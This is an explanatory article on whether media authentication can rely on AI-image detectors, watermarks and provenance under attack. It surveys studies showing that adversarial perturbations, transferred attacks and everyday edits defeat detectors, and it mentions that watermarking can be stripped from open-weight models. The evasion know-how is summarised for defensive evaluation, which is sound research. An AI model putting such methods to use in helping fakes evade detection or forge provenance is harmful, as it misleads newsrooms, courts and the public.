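# Can media authentication rely on the robustness of generative models under attack?

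## What does it mean for media authentication to rely on robustness?

Media authentication means establishing where an image, video or sound recording came from and whether anyone has changed it. Newsrooms check a stranger's footage before they publish it, courts check recordings before they rely on them, and social media platforms check far more uploads than any staff could look at. Generative AI, software that produces new pictures, video or speech on request, has made inspection by trained people much less useful, so they increasingly look for technical signals instead.

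Some of those signals depend on the AI system behind a fake. The system may leave an unintended statistical trace in its output, or its operator may deliberately hide a mark there. Anyone who authenticates a photograph this way concludes that a camera probably took it because the software found no trace or mark. That conclusion is only as good as the assumption that a synthetic picture would have shown a trace or mark even after someone had tried to remove it. People usually call this assumption "robustness", and the term covers several different things.

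### What a generative model does

A generative model learns from a large collection of media and then produces new items that resemble those in the collection. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main designs. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one neural network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and training the two against each other improves the fakes. A diffusion model learns how random noise gradually degrades real images and how to reverse that process. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the user's written prompt.

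A generative model samples its output from a probability distribution it has learned, without recording a scene through a lens. If that distribution differs from the one that real cameras produce, the difference may show up as a generator trace, an unintended statistical regularity in the model's output. Gazis and colleagues note that GAN training can produce regularities peculiar to one generator. They also point out that people who make fakes usually edit the model's output before releasing it. Blending edges, matching colours and re-encoding the file hide some traces and add others.

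### Three questions that sound like one

Whether AI made an item, whether anyone altered it, and whether what it shows is true are separate questions. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), mentions photo applications that apply AI touch-ups without the user noticing. A portrait from such an application has been altered by AI but may still show exactly who was in the room. Gazis and colleagues give the example of a news picture in which someone has thinned out a crowd or erased a banner. Ordinary editing software can do that, so the picture may mislead even if no AI was involved. An old, unaltered flood photograph posted as today's news also misleads, though it would pass every technical test. In its 2024 overview of synthetic content, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that a genuine item presented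 out of context can gain false credibility because it has been verified as genuine.

Technical evidence can help answer the first two questions, but the third requires knowledge of the world, such as who was there and what the weather was. Even a flawless record of origin doesn't settle it because, as Young and colleagues put it, trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts whoever signed the record. The first question is also becoming less clear-cut. In the same study, Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of captured and synthetic material, and "did AI make this?" has no yes-or-no answer for a mixture.

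### One photograph and four kinds of evidence

Suppose a photojournalist's picture of a demonstration ends up in a social media feed. Four kinds of evidence, from different stages of the picture's history, can help authenticate it.

The camera can supply signed provenance, a record of a file's origin and edits protected by a cryptographic signature. Devices such as the Nikon Z6 III, the Leica M11-P and Google's Pixel 10 phone follow an open standard for this from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record, called a manifest, contains a number computed from the exact contents of the file. If someone later changes the picture, the number no longer matches, and any change to the manifest itself invalidates the signature. When the picture desk crops and brightens the image, editing software that supports the standard can add those edits to the record and sign again.

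Before publication, the newspaper might add a watermark, an imperceptible signal deliberately added to media so that matching software can find it later. An encoder slightly shifts pixel values, and a decoder later recovers a short message from them, such as an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. AI companies also watermark their output. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

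The newspaper could also compute a soft hash: a compact summary of the file, kept in a database, that still matches after small changes. This leaves the picture itself untouched and works for old archives too. The price is a risk of wrong matches that grows with the database. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, put the tolerable rate for a service with millions of items at one false match in ten million comparisons, or lower. At exactly that rate, one query against ten million stored items still turns up one false match on average. (Many writers say "fingerprint" for a soft hash, and others use the same word for a generator trace, which has caused a good deal of confusion.)

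Once the photograph is uploaded, re-encoding, resizing, screenshots and the platform's own processing can strip its manifest or make it invalid, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues. The photograph then circulates without its history unless the watermark or the soft hash leads back to a stored copy. But the watermark and the hash can interfere with each other. In the same benchmark, adding a watermark changed the soft hash of 62.0% of images so much that it no longer matched, at least for ISCC, the open international standard that the benchmark tested. A publisher who computes the hash before adding the watermark may therefore be unable to find the picture again.

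When a picture has no manifest, watermark or database entry, only a detector can be used. A detector is a classifier that estimates from the content alone whether media is AI-generated or manipulated. Its main appeal is that it needs no cooperation from camera makers, publishers or AI companies.

| Evidence | Who has to act beforehand | Where the evidence sits | How ordinary handling harms it |
|---|---|---|---|
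| Signed provenance | A camera, editing program or AI service signs | With the file, sometimes also in a store | Uploads and screenshots strip or invalidate it |
| Watermark | A publisher or AI company embeds it | In the pixels or the sound | Compression and cropping can weaken it |
| Soft hash | Someone registers the item | In a database | Larger edits move it past the matching threshold |
| Detector | Nobody | In whatever traces the content holds | Compression and re-encoding alter the traces |

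Platforms also use weaker evidence. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) describes unsigned caption and source fields that Google and Meta read to label AI images. Anyone can edit these fields. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in December that Instagram was making users more responsible for labeling what they post. A month earlier, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was testing an automated way to find and tag AI posts. Such a system might wrongly label the photojournalist's own picture as AI. *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI*, Vít's article for the Czech site Root.cz, describes "AI info" labels appearing on ordinary camera photos.

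### Two ways to be wrong

The false positive rate is the share of authentic items, such as real photographs, that a check wrongly flags as synthetic or marked. The true positive rate is the share of synthetic or marked items that it correctly flags. Most checks produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the check flags an item. A lower threshold catches more synthetic or marked items but also wrongly flags more authentic ones, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

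Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a platform that checked ten million unmarked photographs a day would mislabel ten thousand of them as watermarked. The team rejects a popular summary score, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, because most of that area comes from thresholds that produce more false positives than any platform could tolerate.

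Watermark checks can also produce false positives, because the decoder has to decide whether a mark is present, and the error rate depends on the rule it uses. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the error-correcting decoder of TrustMark, a freely available watermark, reported a mark on between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the variant. They recommend that whoever checks an image test for the specific message they expect to find. Signature checks have, for practical purposes, no such statistical error. Signed provenance can still mislead for other reasons, such as a stolen key or a false statement that someone signed.

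False positives harm more than the individual photographer. Gazis and colleagues describe the "liar's dividend", the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. A checking tool that often flags real recordings as fake makes this easier.

### Accidental damage and deliberate attack

Most media is damaged unintentionally, through compression, resizing, cropping or screenshots. An attack is a change someone makes deliberately to defeat the authentication check. NIST's 2024 overview calls a watermark "robust" if it survives typical innocuous changes and "secure" if it withstands attempts to remove, tamper with or forge it. Much of the literature uses "robust" for both, so readers can mistake a result about compression for a result about attackers.

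Gowal and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let *f* be the encoder that adds a mark to an image *x*, let *τ* (tau) be an edit, and let the decoder *g* return 1 when it finds the mark and 0 otherwise. Everyday robustness is the average of *g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))) over many images and the edits people commonly make. Security depends on the lowest value an attacker can reach by choosing *τ*. If a mark survives 99 out of 100 equally common edits, its average is 99%, but its detection rate is zero against an attacker who discovers the one edit that removes it. Gowal and colleagues call the worst-case problem largely unsolved, and the usual approach to it is to train the system on attacks.

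Some systems fail the easier test. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, and previewed a tool for recognising its pictures. *Meta AI detector fails to spot its own cropped images* (The News International, 2026) reports Meta's claim that an invisible watermark let the tool work even on cropped pictures. When Reuters tested the tool, it missed more than half of Meta's own images after cropping alone, according to *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse* (Sarwar, 2026).

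Cropping an image can be ordinary handling or an attack, depending on why someone does it, and real attackers often use crude methods. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, reports a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 attempts to fool it, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than sophisticated optimisation. A check that breaks under ordinary handling therefore also fails against attackers, but surviving ordinary handling is much weaker evidence that a check can resist them.

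The sophisticated version of the attack uses an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a model misjudges it. The change is slight and can be too small for a person to see. How hard it is to find depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows how the system works inside. Without that knowledge, a black-box attacker has to submit files and read the answers, or attack a similar model and hope the result carries over. NIST's taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and notes that recent ones typically need fewer than a thousand queries. This is a problem for anyone offering the public a free checking tool, because every answer the tool gives also gives attackers information. Google says it aims for SynthID-Image to make black-box attacks too expensive to carry out at scale, which its developers consider more achievable than stopping a determined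 white-box attacker.

Attackers also have different goals. Evasion means making synthetic media pass as authentic or unmarked. Forgery means making media appear to have an origin it does not have, including making authentic media look synthetic. Forgery is the main danger for the photojournalist's picture. Young and colleagues describe a case in which someone makes a trivial edit to a real photograph with an AI tool, the tool accurately records that it modified the image, and a carelessly designed display reduces that record to "AI-generated". According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective techniques, a useful signal should resist both disappearance and false attribution. These requirements conflict because a decoder tuned to detect faint, damaged marks is also more likely to find marks that nobody put there.

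### Three meanings of "robustness of generative models"

Relying on robustness can mean expecting generator traces to persist, so that a model's output stays statistically recognisable after compression, editing and deliberate attempts to disguise it. These traces are an unplanned by-product of how present models work. No one has promised to preserve them, and a better model may leave fewer. Whether authentication can rely on them depends on how well detectors withstand deliberate evasion and whether generative models can be counted on to leave a trace at all.

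Relying on robustness can also mean relying on watermarks to survive attacks. The term "generative model" is loose here, because SynthID-Image adds its watermark after the picture is complete and works with any generator, so the robustness belongs to the watermarking software and the decoder. We can assess it by asking how hard an invisible watermark is to remove or forge, which limits mathematicians have proved, and which defences withstand serious testing.

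The remaining sense of robustness is the model's own resistance to people who want to alter or misuse it. Alteration matters directly to authentication. NIST's 2024 overview explains that most watermarking code runs alongside the model or after it, so anyone who holds the source code can switch the marking off, and that where developers have trained the model itself to mark its output, a little further training may undo that. The problem is most acute for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so the test of this sense is whether such a model can be relied on to keep a mark. Misuse is less directly relevant. NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers attacks that get round a model's safeguards against harmful requests. Stronger safeguards would presumably mean fewer fakes, but they wouldn't help an editor decide whether a recording she already has is authentic.

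Robustness in one sense does not imply robustness in the others. A watermark might survive every crop and screenshot, yet a particular fake can still lack one because it was made with a model that never added it. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to lack watermarks for this reason. Signed provenance on an authentic photograph does not depend on any of the three properties, but it does depend on cameras, signing keys and the honesty of signers, which have their own weaknesses.

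## How well do detectors hold up against deliberate evasion?

A generator trace helps an editor only if a detector can still find it after an attacker has altered the picture. Tests on still images show fairly consistently that detectors good at separating unaltered real and synthetic images often do no better than guessing, or worse, once someone alters the images to fool them. The attacker usually doesn't need access to the detector's internals. How far performance falls depends on the type of detector, what the attacker knows, and what happens to the picture before it is checked.

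### How detectors decide

Most detectors are neural networks trained on large numbers of images labelled as real or generated. The features that separate the two are learned in training rather than specified by hand. They tend to be faint regularities among neighbouring pixels, such as the repeating pattern some generators leave when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. One widely tested detector, called Corvi after one of its designers, omits the shrinking step at the start of the usual network because shrinking would remove the fine detail that contains these artefacts.

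These regularities are specific to particular generators and file formats, so a detector that relies on them can fail on new material even when no one is trying to evade it. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested published detectors on new images from four generators, and two of the detectors did no better than guessing until retrained.

Another family of detectors starts from general image features. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns any picture into a list of numbers that describe it. The detector UnivFD leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a weighted sum of 768 of these numbers. Having so few weights to train limits how closely it can fit the quirks of one generator, which probably explains why it works better on images from generators that were not in its training data.

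Nearly all the experiments score detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random synthetic image as more suspicious than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the detector almost always rates the real image as more suspicious. The SynthID-Image team's objection to this measure applies here too.

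CLIP's features also remain useful when images are heavily degraded. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) simulated severe platform processing by blurring, shrinking and compressing images and adding noise. The AUC of the CLIP-based detector UnivFD fell only from 0.914 to 0.897, while Corvi's fell from 0.854 to 0.559.

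Reconstruction-based detectors need no training at all. Stable Diffusion, Flux and similar generators are latent diffusion models, which do their work on a compressed version of the image. An encoder *E* compresses pixels into this form and a decoder *D* turns the finished result back into pixels. The two together make up the model's autoencoder. A picture that came out of *D* should survive another trip through *E* and *D* almost unchanged, whereas a photograph usually loses more. The detector AEROBLADE therefore computes

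Δ(*x*) = *d*(*x*, *D*(*E*(*x*))),

where *d* measures how different two images look, and treats a small Δ as a sign that the image *x* is synthetic. An operator who wants to cover several generators runs several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error.

A clear blue sky is easy to reconstruct whether the image is real or generated, so AEROBLADE can mistake a plain photograph for a fake. A later detector, HFI, corrects for this by subtracting the reconstruction error of a slightly blurred copy. RDD, the newest of the three, also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes a synthetic image harder to reconstruct but has little effect on a real one.

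### Why a small change is enough

A very simple detector might multiply each of an image's *n* pixel values *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and add the results, *s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with a high *s* meaning "synthetic". An attacker who can change each value by at most *ε* can lower *s* by as much as *ε* Σ|*w*ᵢ|, because every change can be chosen to push the sum down. Random noise of the same size pushes the sum up in some places and down in others, so most of it cancels and its typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. For a colour image 256 pixels square, which has 196,608 values, the deliberate change is several hundred times as effective as the noise if the weights are of similar size.

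Real detectors are more complicated than a sum, but for small changes they behave enough like one for the argument to hold. Eddoubi and colleagues checked this using random noise as a control. The noise cut the average AUC of seven detectors by 10% to 16%, depending on its strength, while calculated changes within the same limits cut it by 65% to 87%. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target detector, the AUC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.05 or less for the other two.

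CLIP-based detectors were among those seven. The attacker has to shift CLIP's features to change the verdict, but the same calculation covers both steps. Resistance to compression gives little protection, because compression disturbs the features more or less at random, while an attacker picks the disturbance that most affects the verdict. Anyone can also download CLIP, so the attacker already has most of the detector.

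Reconstruction-based detectors can be evaded even though they contain no trained classifier to attack, because an attacker can target the autoencoder instead. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) changed synthetic images so that the autoencoder would reconstruct them badly, which is enough for them to pass as photographs. The usual distinction between white-box and black-box attackers hardly applies here, because anyone who makes a fake with an open-weight model has its autoencoder, the component the defender most wants to use.

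The August 2026 experiment tested AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD on 100 real images and 300 synthetic ones from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Only the synthetic images were altered. Detection generally became unreliable, with an AUC of 0.5 or lower, when the attacker could change each pixel value by three or four steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes computed for one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another. Light compression helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression weakened them more than it weakened the attack. *Fragile Reconstruction* (April 2026), a study of three such detectors and four generative models, found the same weakness, with accuracy close to zero.

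Demchenko and colleagues tested only a few hundred images, and they concede that their stronger attack leaves more visible marks. They also expect less success against proprietary generators, whose autoencoders attackers may not have. But the vulnerability follows from the detection principle itself, and three detectors with different corrections all showed it. RDD held up only slightly better than the other two.

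RDD has an optional component that tests how well the diffusion model, as distinct from the autoencoder, can handle the image. In the same experiment, this component became more accurate on Midjourney images as the attack grew stronger, because the changes had pushed the fakes away from anything the model would produce. It recovered a good deal of performance against one of the two attacks and much less against the other. An attacker who fools a detector therefore may not have erased the generator's trace, and may have added a new one. This gives some help to a forensic examiner with time to try several methods. It helps an automatic filter much less, because an attacker who learns which checks the filter runs can try to defeat them all at once.

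### Why one attack fools several detectors

Black-box attacks that use a substitute detector depend on transfer, the tendency of a change built against one detector to fool another. Transfer happens because networks with the same foundation and the same task tend to rely on similar features.

Eddoubi and colleagues built changes to fool each of seven detectors, then tested them on the other six. Changes built against one CLIP-based detector cut the AUC of the other CLIP-based detectors by between 78% and 95%, but lowered the AUC of Corvi and an older artefact classifier by at most 5.5%. Changes built against either of those two cut the other's AUC by more than 93%, but reduced the AUC of two of the three CLIP-based detectors by less than 10%. A defender could conclude from this that a secret detector from an unexpected family is fairly safe.

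An attacker can also defeat detectors outside the targeted group by building one change against a mixed set of them. In the same experiment, each detector was left out in turn while the remaining six were attacked together. Every omitted detector lost between 55% and 98% of its performance. Corvi, which the CLIP-based attacks had barely affected, fell from 0.99 to 0.13.

The RAID benchmark applies this method on a large scale so that developers can test new detectors without running attacks themselves. It began with 72,000 adversarial images, made by altering each of 4,800 real and 19,200 synthetic images at three strengths. Two further sets, made with other attack methods, bring the current release to 216,000. The main test of the benchmark is how its images affect detectors that were not used to make them. The table gives the AUC at the middle strength for five such detectors, which other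 groups designed and trained.

| Detector | Untouched images | RAID images |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |

All five detectors perform worse under attack. Three become poor, and the other two rank real photographs as more suspicious than fakes. The performance of four simple detectors built for comparison fell by only 13% to 28%. Attacks can transfer to a truly unfamiliar detector, but they do so unevenly, so an attacker who gets one attempt at an unknown system can't count on success.

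RAID's images are also easier to spot than the word "adversarial" may suggest. The paper does not call the changes imperceptible, and at the two higher strengths they measurably alter the structure of the picture. The saved files also have not gone through any platform processing. Compressing images from the middle strength reduced losses among the CLIP-based detectors from at least 86% to between 45% and 67%, but helped the artefact classifiers little. A detector that fails on RAID is almost certainly weak, but the paper stresses that one that passes may still fail against an attacker who studies it specifically.

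### When a platform processes the picture first

Mavali and colleagues designed their experiment around the possibility that the resizing and compression that follow an upload destroy an attacker's changes. If they did, most of the laboratory results would matter little. The experiment tested Corvi, UnivFD and two versions of a detector called DRCT, one of which uses CLIP, on 750 real and 750 synthetic images. The synthetic images included pictures from GPT-4o and a set that people had already mistaken for photographs. In four of the five attacks, the attacker worked only on substitute detectors, and in the fifth, the attacker sent the target a limited number of queries. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most about 3% of the brightness range.

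The team simulated the processing that social networks apply, because uploading thousands of fakes would have broken the platforms' rules and nobody could have repeated the test exactly. Moderate processing represents an ordinary upload, and heavy processing represents something like repeated sharing. The figures are AUCs averaged across the four detectors.

| Attack | No processing | Moderate | Heavy |
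|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| Built on one substitute detector | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Built on several substitutes | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Several substitutes, with varied inputs | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| One fixed pattern for every image | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Queries to the target | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

The processing in an ordinary upload removes much of the fixed pattern's effect but barely weakens the strongest attack. The processing that does weaken that attack also lowers the detectors' score to 0.666 on unattacked images, so a platform can't solve the problem by compressing images harder. With 5% false positives allowed, the detectors caught 59.7% of untouched fakes on average, but none of the fakes that had gone through the strongest attack and an ordinary upload.

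The AUC can fall so far below 0.5 because the experiment also altered the real photographs to make them look synthetic. An attacker who alters only fakes would produce less extreme figures but still get the fakes through. The paper reports its results inconsistently. For the attack on several substitutes, the text gives an average AUC of 0.14 and the main table gives 0.001. For the strongest attack, the text gives 0.02 and the table gives 0.000. Either set of figures would make a detector useless, but 0.001 looks extreme compared with the results in RAID, where a similar attack of the same strength left seven detectors with AUCs between 0.05 and 0.45. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on attacked examples, a method called adversarial training, partly protected UnivFD but somewhat reduced its accuracy on unaltered images.

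Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, gave the attacker access to the detector's inner workings but much less freedom to alter the image. The attacker could change only a strip across the top or bottom, where people put captions on memes, and the changes had to survive simulated resizing, compression and screenshots. A CLIP-based detector's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.705, and the share of fakes it missed rose from 5.5% to 78%. A single pattern reused on many images was less effective, and about a third of fakes went undetected.

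The direction of this result is believable, but its size is doubtful. A detector that misses 78% of the fakes in a balanced test can be at most 61% accurate, yet the paper reports an accuracy of 88.5%. A second table gives an AUC of 0.938 for what appears to be the same attack. The synthetic pictures came from only ten prompts, and the real ones came from STL-10, a research collection of photographs 96 pixels wide. Enlarging those photographs may have given the detector an easy cue unrelated to AI.

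### Commercial detectors

Newsrooms and platforms mostly buy detection as a service, and vendors keep their models secret, which helps somewhat against evasion. Mavali and colleagues tested their strongest attack on HIVE, a widely used commercial detector, using changes computed on the four academic detectors and no knowledge of HIVE. On 200 images, HIVE's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.766, a much smaller drop than for any of the academic detectors. But at a 5% false positive rate, the share of fakes it caught fell from 99% to 30%. HIVE's staff confirmed the results.

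The attack also made the service flag real photographs as fake. This was its main effect on one of the two image sets, where the service correctly cleared only 69.4% of the altered real photographs at the threshold HIVE recommends. That percentage is rough because the set held only a hundred images. Someone who wanted to discredit the photojournalist's picture of the demonstration could circulate a copy altered this way and invite people to run the check themselves.

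In an even smaller trial, Eddoubi and colleagues sent 50 synthetic images to HIVE and its competitor Sightengine, before and after altering them. Sightengine recognised 66% of the originals and none of the altered copies, while HIVE's detection rate fell from 60% to 44%. HIVE's detector caught nearly all unaltered fakes in the other study but only 60% in this one, which shows how much advertised accuracy depends on the choice of images.

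*Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, from Succinct Labs, is the largest commercial comparison, and it used no calculated attack. It tested seven paid services on 1,563 authentic images and 7,815 synthetic ones from five recent generators, with an emphasis on pictures useful for fraud, such as doctored receipts, damaged cars and parcels on doorsteps. Before any alteration, TruthScan detected 95.3% of the synthetic images, AI or Not 93.8% and Resemble 81.4%, while the other four services each detected fewer than half. All seven rarely flagged real photographs.

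The team then applied a mild and a strong combination of everyday photo edits to the Grok and Gemini images, which the services had found hardest to detect. The attacker in this scenario has ordinary software and doesn't know which detector will be used. In Succinct's headline result, detection rates fell from 98% to 36% for TruthScan, from 90% to 11% for Resemble and from 90% to 13% for AI or Not. These starting figures differ from the overall rates, so they must describe only part of the images. TruthScan remained usable on Gemini images even after the strong edits, but on Grok images even the mild edits made most of the services impractical. Neither averaging the seven scores nor flagging an image when any one service did reversed the losses.

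Succinct has an interest in this outcome. It builds cryptographic proof software, and its *Introducing ZCAM* argues that detection is a "dead end" and presents the company's own camera app for proving that photographs are real. In the benchmark's favour, the researchers registered their hypothesis in advance and published the images and detector scores. However, they edited only synthetic images, so the experiment cannot rule out that a detector gives all blurry, compressed files lower scores but still ranks edited fakes above equally edited photographs. Some reporting has made the fall look more general than it was. Biometric Update's *ZCAM app brings cryptographic proof to photos for KYC fraud use cases* describes tools that began with over 90% accuracy, but most of the seven did not.

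### What training against accidental damage achieves

The NTIRE 2026 challenge, a competition held with a major computer vision conference, suggests that better training can largely solve the problem of everyday edits, which were enough to defeat those services. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, assembled 108,750 real and 185,750 synthetic images from 42 generators and used 36 kinds of transformation. They applied one to five randomly chosen distortions to half of the test images, treating real and synthetic images the same way. There were 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid solutions.

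The winning team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, reached an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on distorted ones. A team from Ant International was a close second, and the third-placed team was well behind at 0.925 on distorted images. Scores on clean images were a poor guide to scores on distorted ones. The ninth-placed team nearly matched the winners on clean images, at 0.995, but scored 0.834 on distorted ones. The top teams had trained very large models on a million or more images, with heavy artificial distortion added to the images.

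These results are good evidence that a detector can withstand compression, blur and resizing if its makers prepare it for them. They are weaker evidence that a detector can recognise pictures from generators it wasn't trained on. The organisers kept most of the best recent models out of the official training set, but entrants could add their own material, and the winners trained on pictures from commercial systems such as Nano Banana Pro and Seedream.

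These results provide almost no evidence about attackers. The organisers used their own detectors to help choose difficult distortions and included a few techniques designed to erase watermarks, but they drew the distortions at random and did not tailor any of them to a particular entry. In the simple sum above, random damage mostly cancels out, but an attack does not. Mavali and colleagues drove the scores of four detectors towards zero, even though all four had been trained on compressed and blurred images and scored well on them.

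The challenge also ranked entries by AUC alone, without a fixed threshold, so the ranking doesn't show how many fakes an entry catches at a given false positive rate. If the scores for real and synthetic images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.972 would mean catching about 65% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%, and only about 35% at 0.1%. The winners' actual detection rates may be higher or lower. Processing speed also limits use on a large platform. The Ant International entry processes about 2.2 images a second on one high-end processor, so ten million uploads a day would require more than fifty of them.

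### Video and cloned voices

The figures above all come from still images and do not carry over directly to video or sound. Detectors for video and cloned voices are often neural networks too, so in principle they are open to the same kind of attack. How well an attack would work in practice depends on conditions that image tests leave out. An attacker's changes to a video have to keep working from frame to frame and after compression, while changes to a voice may have to survive a telephone line, which discards much of the sound. The same conditions also damage the traces that detectors need, so they could favour either the attacker or the detector.

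Tests on real deepfakes from the internet don't show how well a detector resists deliberate evasion. Eddoubi and colleagues class *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of videos, recordings and images that circulated in 2024, with the tests of new material and ordinary damage. Doing well on such a collection would show that a voice detector can handle the fakes people were already sharing. It would still need a separate test against an attacker who knows what kind of detector to expect and prepares a recording to get past it.

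## Can a generative model be relied on to leave a trace or keep a mark?

Every detector depends on the generator leaving a trace or mark it can find. Current image generators do leave traces, and in unaltered files these are distinctive enough to identify one model among dozens. But the traces come from particular components, which developers replace for their own reasons, and attackers can often erase the traces without visibly damaging the image. A deliberate mark is more dependable when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users never receive an unmarked picture, but it is much less dependable once other people have the model's weights.

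### Where the traces come from

Many generators first produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it. Suppose a row of values has to double in length. The textbook method inserts a zero after each value and smooths the result with a filter. If *X*(*f*) describes how much the original row varies at frequency *f*, the longer row has

*Y*(*f*) = *H*(*f*) · *X*(2*f*),

where *H* describes the filter. Because *X* is periodic, *X*(2*f*) contains the broad shapes of the picture twice, once where they belong and once as a spurious copy among the finest details. A perfect filter would delete the copy, but real filters leave some of it. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) compared three ways of enlarging and traced the artefacts in GAN images to this step. Diffusion models leave regular patterns of their own, according to *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*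 (2023).

In a latent diffusion model, most of the trace seems to come from the decoder, which enlarges the image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) examined photographs in which Stable Diffusion had repainted one region. The background had changed too, because the whole picture passes through the autoencoder. Sending real photographs through the autoencoder without generating anything reproduced 97.3% of that change, and the diffusion process added 1.6%. Removing a lamp post with such a tool may therefore spread the trace across the entire picture, and a detector that responds to the trace could flag a genuine scene as synthetic.

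A model's trace also depends on its training. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) found that changing only the random starting values of a training run was enough to produce a distinguishable trace. Preliminary results in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) suggested that the same design leaves different traces when trained on different image collections.

### Naming the model behind an image

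Traces differ between models, so a classifier can use them for attribution, or identifying the model that made an image. Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, cut each image into squares 64 pixels wide. A small neural network scores every square for each candidate model, and the method uses the average scores to identify the model. The method was right for 98.9% of images from 25 generators given the same captions, and for 95.0% of images in a second collection, gathered online from 27 open and commercial generators. The best earlier method they tested was right for 62.0% and 57.3%, respectively.

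About ten of the 25 generators share one autoencoder, so the decoder can't account for everything the classifier uses. The rest might come from the models' weights, but each generator ran with fixed settings. Livne and colleagues concede that they can't tell how much of the trace comes from the weights and how much from the settings. If much of it comes from the settings, a user who changes them may change the apparent source.

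The classifier relies on very fine texture. Its accuracy held up when the team removed the broad shapes from the test images but collapsed when they removed the fine detail. They also combined the fine texture of generated images with real photographs, and as they strengthened the texture, the classifier attributed more of the images to the generator. The team was studying what the network responds to and did not test deliberate evasion, but the result means that a trace in a picture does not prove that a generator made the scene.

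Attribution also requires a list of candidate generators. The classifier was trained on 17 generators and tested on images from ten others. It often flagged the new generators as unknown, but it confidently attributed images from adapted versions of a familiar model to another model in the same family. Public model-sharing sites host hundreds of thousands of such versions, so an investigator is more likely to identify a model's family than the exact model.

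### How specific a trace can be

The reconstruction-based detectors described earlier depend on the decoder's trace. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) measured how closely a detector's autoencoder has to match the generator's. The experiment sent images through eight autoencoders and used a general vision model to measure how much each image changed. At a false positive rate of 5%, the method caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the correct decoder, but 7% to 42% when it used near-identical versions of that decoder.

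One of the four generators, Stable Diffusion XL, has two official autoencoders whose weights differ only slightly. Pandey detected 7% of the generator's images with one and 100% of the same images with the other. Pandey looked for the second autoencoder only after the first had failed, and tested just 200 images per generator, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

An examiner therefore needs the exact decoder, and often can't get it. No autoencoder in the main comparison detected more than 8.5% of images from Adobe Firefly, whose design is not public. DALL·E 2 produces pixels without an autoencoder, so it has no decoder to match. Ordinary handling also weakens the trace. Detectors that Pandey trained to recognise it lost between 19 and 27 percentage points after a single resize and re-save, or a mild blur. The best single autoencoder detected only 37% of the synthetic images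 in a collection of pictures from the web.

### Why traces go out of date

When developers change a decoder or adopt a new design, they may unintentionally remove the pattern that existing detectors learned. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tracked the effect on AI-generated images in online misinformation. The detector RINE caught 75% of the synthetic images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while B-Free's detection rate fell from 71% to 42%. Neither detector had become more likely to flag authentic pictures.

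Detectors do considerably better when trained on newer data. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a detector called FOX, which reached an average AUC of 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. RINE and B-Free, retrained on the same data as FOX, scored 0.837 and 0.888 on those 14. These AUCs are not directly comparable with the detection rates above, but they suggest that much of the decline came from old training data and that recent generators still leave detectable traces.

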